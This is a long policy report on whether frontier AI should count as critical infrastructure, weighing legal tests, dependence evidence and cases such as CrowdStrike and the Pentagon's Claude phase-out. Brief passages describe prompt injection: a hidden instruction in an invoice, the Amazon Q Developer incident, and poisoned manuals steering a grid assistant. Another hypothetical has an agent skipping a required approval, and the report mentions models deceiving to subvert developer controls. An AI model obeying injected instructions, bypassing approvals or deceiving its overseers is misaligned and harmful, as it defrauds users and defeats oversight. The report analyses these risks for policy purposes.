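# Will advanced AI become one of the most critical systems, and what assurance would that require?

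## The claim and what it assumes

Critical infrastructure is the legal category of systems and assets that a government judges vital to security, the economy or public health. In the United States, it includes energy, water, finance and communications. Since at least 2023, researchers, advocacy groups and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have argued that AI belongs in the same category, or soon will.

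The full claim is that AI systems will soon do work in which a failure causes severe harm, and that the people and simpler machines that could have taken over from them will be gone. A handful of models will do that work for a great many users, so one fault can affect all of them at once. The claim is also that society needs strong evidence about any such system, and more of it the more harm the system can do. For AI, the evidence has to cover both whether outsiders can steal, corrupt or shut down the system and whether the system does what the people in charge of it intend.

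### Terms, and what AI agents can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, that let it take actions over many steps as well as answer questions.

Security means protecting an AI system against theft, tampering, hostile inputs and forced outage. Alignment means that a system pursues what its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) intend and stays within the limits they set, even in situations its training did not cover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak calls this "robust reasonable compliance" in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Where the specification is clear, the system follows it exactly, and elsewhere it follows the spirit of the specification as ordinary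 people would read it.

Security and alignment can fail separately. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that AI systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present, and that attackers can also craft inputs to get the results they want. Suppose an agent pays a hospital's invoices. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent sends him the money, security has failed. If the agent skips a required approval because its manager told it to clear the backlog by Friday, alignment has failed without an attacker. The two properties sometimes overlap. Barak's "robust" includes obeying the specification even when an adversary supplies part of the input, which a security engineer would consider part of security.

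Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence and argument open to inspection. A vendor's claim alone is not enough. Users are dependent on a system when they can no longer do without it without unacceptable losses. A fallback keeps ordinary use from becoming dependence by providing another way to do the task, using people or simpler machines, when the system fails.

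By late 2026, AI agents could complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

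In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes even the headline figure as a guide to real work. He cites data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, and argues that agents there handle far shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He also notes that benchmark charts usually set the bar at a success rate of 50 or 80 percent. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a system that fails one time in five would be too unreliable for a power station's control room.

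### Who makes the claim

The plainest statement of the claim comes from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), it said that the AI sector "already bears the hallmarks of critical infrastructure" and called on the President to designate it as such. It argues that public and private services have built AI into their work, that a handful of companies build the underlying models, and that AI and the older infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on each other, so one attack could spread through several of them. Designation would bring duties, such as incident reporting. It would also give the industry access to a range of federal services, tools and resources, Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

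Sella Nevo, who helped create RAND's scale of five security levels for AI, makes a more conditional case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay. He describes AI as a growing dependency in defence, software development and cybersecurity. If US national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, he writes, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He therefore wants the government to develop the tools for the top level, Security Level 5, now and decide later where to use them. His argument assumes less than the advocacy group's, since it requires a fair chance that AI will become critical rather than a finding that it already is.

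Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), an early statement from an AI company, recommended treating the advanced AI sector as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'", but only in how closely companies and government cooperate. It suggested that this could take the form of a sub-sector within the existing information technology sector. It argued that the technology is strategic, so its theft or misuse could disrupt economies and national security. This argument relied little on society's dependence on AI. A stolen model could do great damage even if no hospital or ministry had ever used it, so this is a different argument for some of the same protections.

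Three years later the company described something closer to dependence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US national security agencies use the company's model, Claude, extensively for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis. A seller has reasons to call its product mission-critical. The statement is evidence that the agencies use Claude, but it doesn't establish whether they could manage without it.

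The broadest expert statement, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It argues that the gap between AI adoption and AI security keeps widening. Several of its authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for firms that sell the kind of testing and monitoring it recommends. They disclose this at length, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the recommendations.

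### Three relations between AI and infrastructure

Arguments on this subject often run together three different situations.

One situation is AI used inside existing infrastructure, such as when a bank screens payments with it or a grid operator uses it to predict which equipment needs maintenance. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

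Another is the AI service as infrastructure in its own right. A few companies run frontier models in data centres, and banks, hospitals, software firms and ministries all use them over the network, much as they draw on the grid. The risk is that this shared service fails. It also depends on other infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so a long blackout would also cause an AI outage.

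AI can also be used to attack infrastructure. In an August 2026 open letter published by OpenAI, companies called for a collective response to AI-enabled cyberattacks, with particular support for operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists cloud providers, telecoms and financial firms among the signatories.

The claim is about AI used within infrastructure and AI services that are themselves infrastructure. The hacking skill of frontier models is not evidence that anyone depends on them, since a water utility would need better defences against AI-equipped hackers even if it had never bought an AI product. This skill matters to the claim only because stronger attackers can also attack the AI systems that others rely on.

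*The Invisible Backbone* mixes all three. It opens with the thousands of software vulnerabilities that Anthropic says its Claude Mythos model found, which concerns AI as a weapon, and then lists uses of AI inside agencies and firms. Many of these involve older, specialised software. For example, banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and the Department of Transportation predicts flight delays with machine learning. Such systems can matter a great deal to their owners, but nothing suggests that they run on a common frontier model, so they don't support the fear that one flaw could bring down many sectors at once.

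### The six premises

The argument breaks into six steps, which later sections take up by number.

1. AI will hold roles in which failure is severe.
2. Fallbacks will wither, so that use becomes dependence.
3. A few models will serve many users, so that users share failures.
4. This will happen soon.
5. Critical systems need assurance in proportion to the harm they can do.
6. For AI, this means assurance of alignment as well as security.

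Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and mostly predictions. Premise 5 is normative. Premise 6 is partly both, because it applies the norm in premise 5 to AI using a factual belief about how AI systems go wrong. If each of the four predictions has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 41 percent. That figure understates the strength of the argument, because cheaper and more capable models would shift the likelihood of all four in the same direction, and large parts of the conclusion would still hold if one premise were false.

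Some evidence suggests that AI does not yet hold many severe roles (premise 1). The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says insecure supply chains and other barriers keep frontier AI in peripheral operations. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) likewise finds that formal adoption in critical infrastructure is cautious and tightly controlled, though it adds that informal use bypasses the checks and is hard for institutions to see. Military use is evidence for the premise, since it reportedly includes operational planning. If the premise never came true, Anthropic's 2023 argument would still stand, because dangerous models would still be worth stealing, but the demand that AI be as dependable as a power grid would lose its basis.

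Adoption figures don't show whether fallbacks wither (premise 2), since a firm may use AI daily and still employ people who know how to work without it. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators preserve fallback paths, which they can do if they are willing to pay for them. With good fallbacks, an outage is expensive but manageable. Against silent corruption, however, a fallback helps only once somebody notices that something is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of 74 studies in which human oversight degraded once an automated system offered an answer. So if premise 2 is false, the case for guarding against outages weakens much more than the case for guarding against tampering and misalignment.

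For shared failures (premise 3), the advocacy group relies on a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, about an "algorithmic monoculture" in which many important decisions rest on the same model. The US military, at least, buys from several suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to four AI companies in July 2025, and by May 2026 had reportedly agreed to use models from eight companies in classified systems. These models could still fail together, because the companies train them on substantially overlapping data. If failures did stay separate, each critical use would still need assurance, but the existing regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies could each deal with failures in their own sector, and the case for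 treating AI as one sector would be much weaker.

What counts as "soon" (premise 4) depends on how long assurance takes to build. If dependence is *T* years off and adequate assurance takes *L* years, the work has to start now whenever *T* is no greater than *L*. Nevo puts *L* for the highest security level at "years". Aviation took far longer. Barak notes that its fatality rate per kilometre fell by roughly two orders of magnitude over 50 years. But *T* may also be larger than capability charts suggest. In January 2025, Barak expected general human-level capability within two to four years, but suspected that the economic and social impact would take significantly longer. If dependence were decades away, the duty in premise 5 would remain, but most of the work could wait until it was clearer which systems needed it.

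Few people would reject proportionate assurance (premise 5) for aircraft, where about one flight in 16 million ends in a fatal accident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) applies the idea to AI, proposing that developers make a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier system. Nevo argues that the market is unlikely to supply enough assurance by itself, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. The sharpest dissent comes from Pete Hegseth, who is a customer for AI as US Secretary of War. He wrote in a memorandum of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be rejecting premise 5, or he may accept it but think that going without AI is the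 greater harm. The other premises describe a danger, but without premise 5 each buyer would decide how much evidence to ask for.

AI differs most from a power grid on alignment (premise 6). An electrical transformer can fail or be sabotaged, but it does not pursue a goal. Gekker and colleagues want threat models for cases in which AI agents act against the systems they operate in. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include both theft of a model's weights and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for security and also for "safety", meaning sound practice in data collection, training and deployment, but most of its recommendations concern attackers. If alignment proved easy, or if critical roles stayed so narrow that a misaligned system could do little in them, a security programme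 like Nevo's would provide most of the assurance required. If premise 6 holds, that assurance is much harder to provide. Barak thinks developers of high-stakes systems should be able to guarantee compliance to any number of "nines" (three nines is 99.9 percent), but says nobody knows how to do this today.

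## What makes a system critical

A system is critical if its loss or corruption would cause severe, widespread harm before a substitute could take over. Loss means the system stops. Corruption means it keeps running but produces wrong results because of an attack, a fault or, in AI, a misaligned goal. A city's only water-treatment plant is critical, but it would not be if the city had enough other plants to cover for it.

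People often use "critical", "safety-critical" and "mission-critical" as if they meant the same thing. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure. A pacemaker is safety-critical, but a faulty one harms only one patient. A mission-critical system is one whose failure stops an organisation from doing its work. An airline's booking system is mission-critical, but if it goes down for a day, many passengers can fly with a competitor. When Anthropic's chief executive wrote that US national security agencies use Claude for "mission-critical" work, he was describing its importance to those agencies. An army's failure is likely to harm its country too, but that further claim needs evidence.

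Critical infrastructure is a legal status, so a government can withhold it from a system the country can't do without, or keep it for one that now has good substitutes.

### The legal tests

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in *Critical infrastructures protection*, a section of the U.S. Code. The definition covers both physical and virtual systems and assets, so it can include software. To qualify, a system or asset must be "so vital to the United States" that its incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

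Congress did not specify how large a debilitating impact must be, how quickly it must occur, or whether having a substitute matters. A policy statement in the same section gives some guidance by setting the goal that disruptions be rare, brief, limited in area and manageable. The definition also leaves out corruption of a system. A model that keeps running but approves fraudulent payments is neither incapacitated nor destroyed in the ordinary sense, though a lawyer could argue that a system nobody can trust has lost its capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four areas of "enduring concern".

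The US government groups critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. In a report to the President, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) proposed a test for adding new ones. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would work through five questions with other agencies and with industry:

1. Is the proposed sector a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
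3. Could disruptions lead to debilitating impacts on security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
4. Does it face risks that existing policies and institutions do not fully address?
5. Do the main parties need to keep up a partnership beyond the arrangements they already have?

The department recommends designation if the answer to all five questions is yes, though it describes the process as a deliberation and "not a fixed algorithm". Americans for Responsible Innovation's version has four parts because it merges the first two questions. Only the question about debilitating impacts is directly about how critical something is. Most of the others concern whether a new sector would be a sensible way to manage the risk, so a system can be critical and still fail the test.

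The European Union starts from services in its Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies and public bodies for which an incident would have "significant disruptive effects" on such services. They have to consider six criteria:

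- the number of users who rely on the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
- the degree and duration of the harm an incident could do
- the entity's market share
- the geographic area an incident could affect, including across borders
- the entity's importance in keeping up a sufficient level of service, given the alternatives

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025) gives non-binding advice on applying them. A service with few users can still matter if those users, such as healthcare providers, rely on it heavily. The guidelines advise governments to consider whether the reliance is time-critical and whether the effects would spread quickly to other sectors. They also advise assessing alternatives by their accessibility, quality, cost and how fast users can switch to them. The Commission warns against reading market share in isolation, because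 a supplier's importance also depends on whether others can step in, and even a small supplier can matter a great deal if nobody else provides what it does.

An entity qualifies under the directive only if its critical infrastructure is physically on the member state's territory, a requirement that fits AI badly. If every hospital in a country relied on a model that ran in American data centres, that country could not list the model's operator under the directive. It would have to use national law instead, which the Commission's guidelines allow.

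### Four questions

These tests reduce to four questions about any system:

1. Severity: how bad is the harm to each person or organisation it reaches?
2. Reach: how many does it hit, including those who depend on the direct users?
3. Speed: how soon after the failure does serious harm begin?
4. Replacement: how soon can a substitute take over?

The European criteria cover severity, reach and replacement, while speed appears mainly in the Commission's guidance. The American definition covers severity and reach, the latter because the impact has to be national.

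How soon a failure causes serious harm has to be compared with how soon the system can be replaced. Let *D* be the time from the failure to the start of serious harm, and *R* the time from the failure until a substitute is working. If *R* is shorter than *D*, users escape serious harm. If *R* is longer, the total harm is roughly *h* × *N* × (*R* − *D*), where *h* is the harm per affected person per hour and *N* is the number of people affected. This is only a rough guide, because harm rarely grows at a constant rate. For example, a hospital copes well with an hour's blackout but badly with a week's, because its generators run out of fuel.

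With corruption, *R* also includes the time it takes for somebody to notice. That can be far longer than the switch itself.

An AI assistant that listens to a hospital's consultations and drafts the doctors' notes is not critical if judged only by the effects of an outage. If it stops, the doctors type their own notes, see fewer patients that day and go home late. The outage's reach may be wide if one company serves hundreds of hospitals, but its severity is low and a substitute is available within minutes.

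Corruption is more worrying. Suppose an update makes the assistant occasionally leave out a patient's allergies. Weeks later, another doctor relies on the note and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. The hospital can switch the assistant off in seconds, but by then it has thousands of records to check. Doctors who read each note carefully before signing it would catch many of the omissions, so how critical the assistant is depends largely on whether they still do.

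A model that dispatches power plants decides which plants run and at what output so that supply matches demand. If it sends instructions to the plants without waiting for a person to approve them, a serious error could black out a region of several million people, including its water pumps and telephone masts. Such an error is high in both severity and reach, and it causes harm quickly.

Whether the model is critical against an outage then depends on how quickly the operators can replace it. Suppose the grid can run safely on its last instructions for ten minutes. If the control room can switch to older dispatch software in five, the operators lose some efficiency and customers notice nothing. If the company has retired that software, no longer has staff trained to use it, and needs two hours to recover, the model is critical. Corruption could be harder to handle here too, because a schedule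 that leaves too little spare capacity looks normal until a large plant trips, and the operators may learn of the error only during the emergency.

### Hard cases

Satellite navigation became critical years after engineers built it. The US military developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces, launched the first satellite in 1978 and declared the system fully operational in 1995. Civilian users then found that the satellites were also a cheap source of precise time. Phone networks, power companies and financial exchanges began to synchronise their equipment with it. Meanwhile, some alternatives disappeared. In 2010, for example, the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, an older navigation system that used radio stations on the ground.

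The satellites did much the same job throughout, but the number of people relying on them changed, as did the time those people would need to manage without them. Criticality therefore depends partly on a system's users, and inspecting the system alone can't establish it. Assessments also go out of date as reliance changes. EU governments have to review their lists of critical entities at least every four years, and US law requires a review of the critical sectors at least every five. That was frequent enough for GPS, but if reliance on an AI model grew from convenience to necessity in two years, the change could easily fall between reviews.

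The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 raises a different problem. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects companies' computers against malicious software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reports that the company sent out an update that included malware signatures, the patterns such programs use to recognise attacks. Windows computers that received it crashed. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

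That was under one percent of all Windows machines, yet the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. TechTarget reported that the effects continued into the following week. Microsoft said the impact was so broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The number of devices is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Judging Falcon unimportant because of its small share of Windows computers would have been the mistake the European Commission warns about.

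The outage was severe by the criteria of speed and replacement. The computers crashed at once, so their owners had no time to prepare. The repair was simple, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply it by hand to each computer unless they could find a way to automate it.

The airlines didn't need Falcon to fly, and most could presumably have gone a day without malware protection and come to no harm. They were vulnerable because Falcon could bring down the computers it ran on. A system can thus be critical because others need what it produces, or because it can break something else they need. An AI agent with permission to change settings across a company's network could be critical in the second way even if the company could easily do without its work. Asking only whether we could manage without a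 system would miss this, so the question about replacement has to cover everything the system can damage.

Space systems and the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that relies on biological resources and biotechnology, show that a system's legal status is a poor guide to how critical it is. The Department of Homeland Security's 2021 report recommended evaluating both as possible critical infrastructure sectors, and Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) publicized the recommendation. In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a body set up by Congress, argued for designating space systems, partly because hostile states had already attacked them and other critical sectors depend on them.

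President Biden added neither space nor the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The memorandum he signed in April 2024 kept the existing 16, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that senior officials thought space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

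Neither reason implies that the country could manage without satellites. If anything, the officials left space out because it matters to so many sectors. Bureaucracy also played a part. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that creating a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every department has to agree on which should lead.

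### AI against the American test

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes CISA's test. The group defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. These include model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips and platforms that deliver AI to customers. The boundary is clear enough for a company like OpenAI or a data centre full of AI chips, but less clear for power lines and fibre-optic cables. The group counts these as part of the AI sector when their owners build them specifically for AI, though they already belong to the energy and communications sectors.

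Frontier models, at least, also plausibly serve a common function. The same model can write software, summarise intelligence and answer a bank's customers, much as one power station can supply electricity for all three. The case is weaker for the older, specialised tools that the group counts alongside them.

The group's best material is on gaps in governance, where it argues that no existing authority covers AI's risks at the scale of its use. It also points to threats that conventional software does not face in the same form. Attackers can poison the data a model learns from, steal its weights, or query it until they can train an imitation. But the group goes too far in listing dependence on a few shared models among the vulnerabilities "without parallels in other sectors". The CrowdStrike outage is a clear parallel, since one supplier's fault reached airlines, hospitals and governments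 on the same day.

The group's paper also avoids the difficulty that officials decided against a separate sector for space. The group says they did so because regulators already had authority over space, whereas nobody has comparable authority over AI. But the reason it quotes from the officials is that space was spread across many sectors, as AI is. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the paper, told Johnson that AI will be "so prevalent" across finance, energy and government that its lead agency needs authority to coordinate them all. That may well be a good argument for coordination, but officials rejected a separate space sector on much the same facts.

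The evidence is mixed on whether the industry needs a new partnership. The group reasonably argues that a company's defences stop at its own perimeter, and that a government can share intelligence no company could gather. Since July 2026, however, the ANCHOR-CI programme has let CISA call meetings on emerging threats at short notice and let its director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson it was still an open question whether the programme would improve on what it replaced. He described the 16 existing sectors as "all over the place" in how they function. He and Hayden still expect the government to cover frontier AI eventually, and Hayden thinks it could do so through an existing sector such as information technology.

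Debilitating harm matters most to whether AI is critical, but the group offers the least evidence for it. The group says a target's risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and it documents the first two fairly well. For example, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. The group's evidence on consequence mostly shows that people use AI. For example, 64 percent of federal employees surveyed in 2024 used it at least several times a week, but that doesn't show they would struggle without it.

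The group does not estimate what an AI outage would cost, which services would stop, or how long their operators could cope. Its strongest examples are military, such as the use of AI for real-time targeting in US operations in Iran. A failure there could be severe, but the group does not show whether commanders could have planned the same operations without AI.

Limited evidence from infrastructure operators points the other way. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one reported that staff used public AI tools without approval. Participants described people asking a chatbot questions and reading the answers, and the researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents or of unapproved use in safety-critical work. The participants were managers describing their own organisations,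 so they may have missed some uses, and the findings don't cover formally approved systems. Still, a day-long outage of these unapproved tools would probably just slow down paperwork at these companies.

Whether AI counts as critical depends heavily on the wording of the test. The Department of Homeland Security asks whether disruptions "could" lead to debilitating impacts, while Americans for Responsible Innovation restates the question as whether they "would". AI probably meets the looser "could" standard already. The Amazon Q incident shows how one compromised coding tool could reach a lot of other software, and an attacker who avoided the syntax error might have done serious damage. The stricter "would" standard, which the statute also uses, requires evidence that essential services would fail and that their operators could not restore them in time.

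## How far society already depends on AI systems

Evidence that essential services would fail without AI is scarce, because most published figures measure how many people use AI. The most useful evidence comes from cases where people lost an AI system or had to replace it.

### Use, reliance and dependence

People use AI when they do a task with its help. An organisation relies on AI when it plans its work around it, for example by setting deadlines or staffing levels on the assumption that the AI will be running. It depends on AI when it no longer has another way to do the work.

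Suppose a benefits office has 40 clerks and gives them a model that summarises applications. At this point the office only uses the model. A year later it has cut its staff to 25 and promised every applicant a decision within five days. It now relies on the model, though staff could clear the backlog from a week's outage by working overtime. Some years later, the office has stopped training clerks in the benefit rules and retired its old case software. Now it depends on the model, because nobody left can decide a claim without it. At all three points, a survey would have found that every clerk used AI.

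Surveys, contracts and usage logs are good evidence only that an organisation uses AI. Staffing plans and the backlogs that build up during outages are evidence that it relies on AI. Showing dependence requires observing the work without the AI, in a drill or a real interruption, and finding that serious harm starts before people or simpler machines can take over. An office that can switch to a rival company's model within a day doesn't depend on its current supplier, though it may still depend on having a model of that kind.

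### The Pentagon and Claude

The US military spent much of 2026 trying to stop using a frontier model, which is the closest thing to a test of dependence on one. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools were used in classified government work, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, run by the data company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, based on the same BBC reporting, adds that Claude and other language models helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for the analysts' superiors.

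The dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. He then announced a six-month phase-out, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

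The Pentagon missed Hegseth's deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. On 11 September it still expected to need until October to move all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth set the deadline, it told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described it as a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information.

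Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, concluded from the delay that these models are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the BBC could not establish the reason for the delay, and it may have other causes too. Commanders at war have good reason to put off replacing any tool that works. The legal position was also unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in late September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

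The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude in an orderly way while Claude kept running, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had stopped overnight. The Pentagon might have switched within days to something worse, or it might have lost part of its analysis for months. The replacements were also AI systems. The department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and some parts of the military began using OpenAI's tools more widely. The military could evidently replace Claude, but the episode doesn't show whether its analysts could go back to working without any language model.

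The phase-out may not even be complete. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for the Pentagon's supply chain or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange and notes that in May he had treated Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds software flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

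### Electricity

Power companies have long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants, according to a 2024 Department of Energy report that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites. One of these specialised programs might flag a transformer that is likely to fail. Language models are newer to the industry, where they help with planning, permits and some operational work. The department's researchers warned that the models' outputs vary at random unless the user takes precautions.

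Some grid control needs no human approval, but most of that automation isn't AI in this sense. For decades, operators have run control loops that adjust power plants every few seconds using fixed formulas rather than learned models.

Where grid operators use language models, the evidence suggests that the models only advise the people who run the grid. *SoK* illustrates a risk of this arrangement with a hypothetical assistant that searches a transmission company's manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure carries it out. Limiting an AI to advice therefore gives less protection than it seems to, though the example isn't evidence that any grid works this way.

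The Australian interviews in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* show how far AI use can spread without dependence. Some managers thought that 80 or 90 percent of their people used public AI tools without approval. These users included administrators with elevated permissions, and unapproved use continued after employers provided official tools. The only organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked public tools early. There was no sign of unapproved use in safety-critical work.

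### Finance and health care

Banking is the strongest example of dependence on older AI. Card payments must be approved or declined almost at once, so bank staff could not check every transaction for fraud. If the fraud model fails, the bank can fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking large purchases in a country the customer has never visited. Those rules would let more fraud through and block more legitimate purchases. That would probably be acceptable for an afternoon, but might not be for a longer outage.

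Evidence on language models in finance mostly concerns office work. A 2025 survey of 120 chief financial officers found them using generative AI to retrieve data, write reports and run forecasts. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators, warned in 2025 that widespread adoption needs monitoring.

In health care, specialised tools are also further along than language models. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025, most of them for reading medical images. Authorisation means only that hospitals may use a device. A radiologist can usually still read a scan unaided, so what matters is whether she does so as well as before the software arrived. Researchers have measured this for colonoscopy, and their results appear below with the other evidence on lost skills.

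### Software

AI reaches critical systems most widely through the code it helps people write. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI writes about 30 percent of the company's code, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, put the average share written by its Copilot tool at 46 percent. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives these figures and notes that both companies have a commercial reason to estimate high.

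Finished code keeps running when the model that wrote it is offline. If every coding assistant stopped tomorrow, a water company's pump-monitoring software would work as before, though its developers would take longer to fix bugs. Any flaws in the code would also remain. In a 2026 survey by the security company Aikido, 20 percent of organisations reported serious vulnerabilities caused by AI-generated code. Without a comparable figure for code written by people, it's hard to tell whether AI made software less secure.

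Operators may not know that an AI agent is running in their systems. A WIRED investigation alleged that an Accenture contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, a coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and could write and deploy software. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) also reports Accenture's response that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the allegations are true, the agent would not have appeared in an inventory of the Pentagon's approved AI tools.

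### When AI services stop

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT returned errors or slow answers for more than ten hours. OpenAI blamed a routine update that cut many of its servers off from the network. On 18 November that year, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes web traffic, kept many users from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude, so switching between the two didn't always help. Neither outage is known to have stopped an essential service.

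Economists have used interruptions like these to measure what users lose. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to digest that news.

Italy had a longer interruption in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block rose. A later version of their study, with more users, found more mixed results, with some less experienced programmers doing better without ChatGPT. A block today might do more damage, because programmers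 in 2023 had used ChatGPT for only a few months and had little time to forget how to work without it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026, far longer than an ordinary outage. The suspension is a weak test of dependence because the model was new, and customers who went back to what they had used in May lost little more than an improvement. A service with no substitute for the model would have been in serious trouble, however, and the suspension shows that a customer who builds on one particular model should plan for losing it for weeks.

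The Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 took down the company's AI assistant, Copilot, along with its email and its meeting software, Teams. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that Canadian hospitals, transit agencies and governments lost email, and that a British trade union described a "serious impact" on the health service. The local effects it lists involve email and communications, and none is specific to Copilot. This is consistent with people using Copilot but being able to manage without it, though the loss of email may have kept complaints about Copilot from being noticed.

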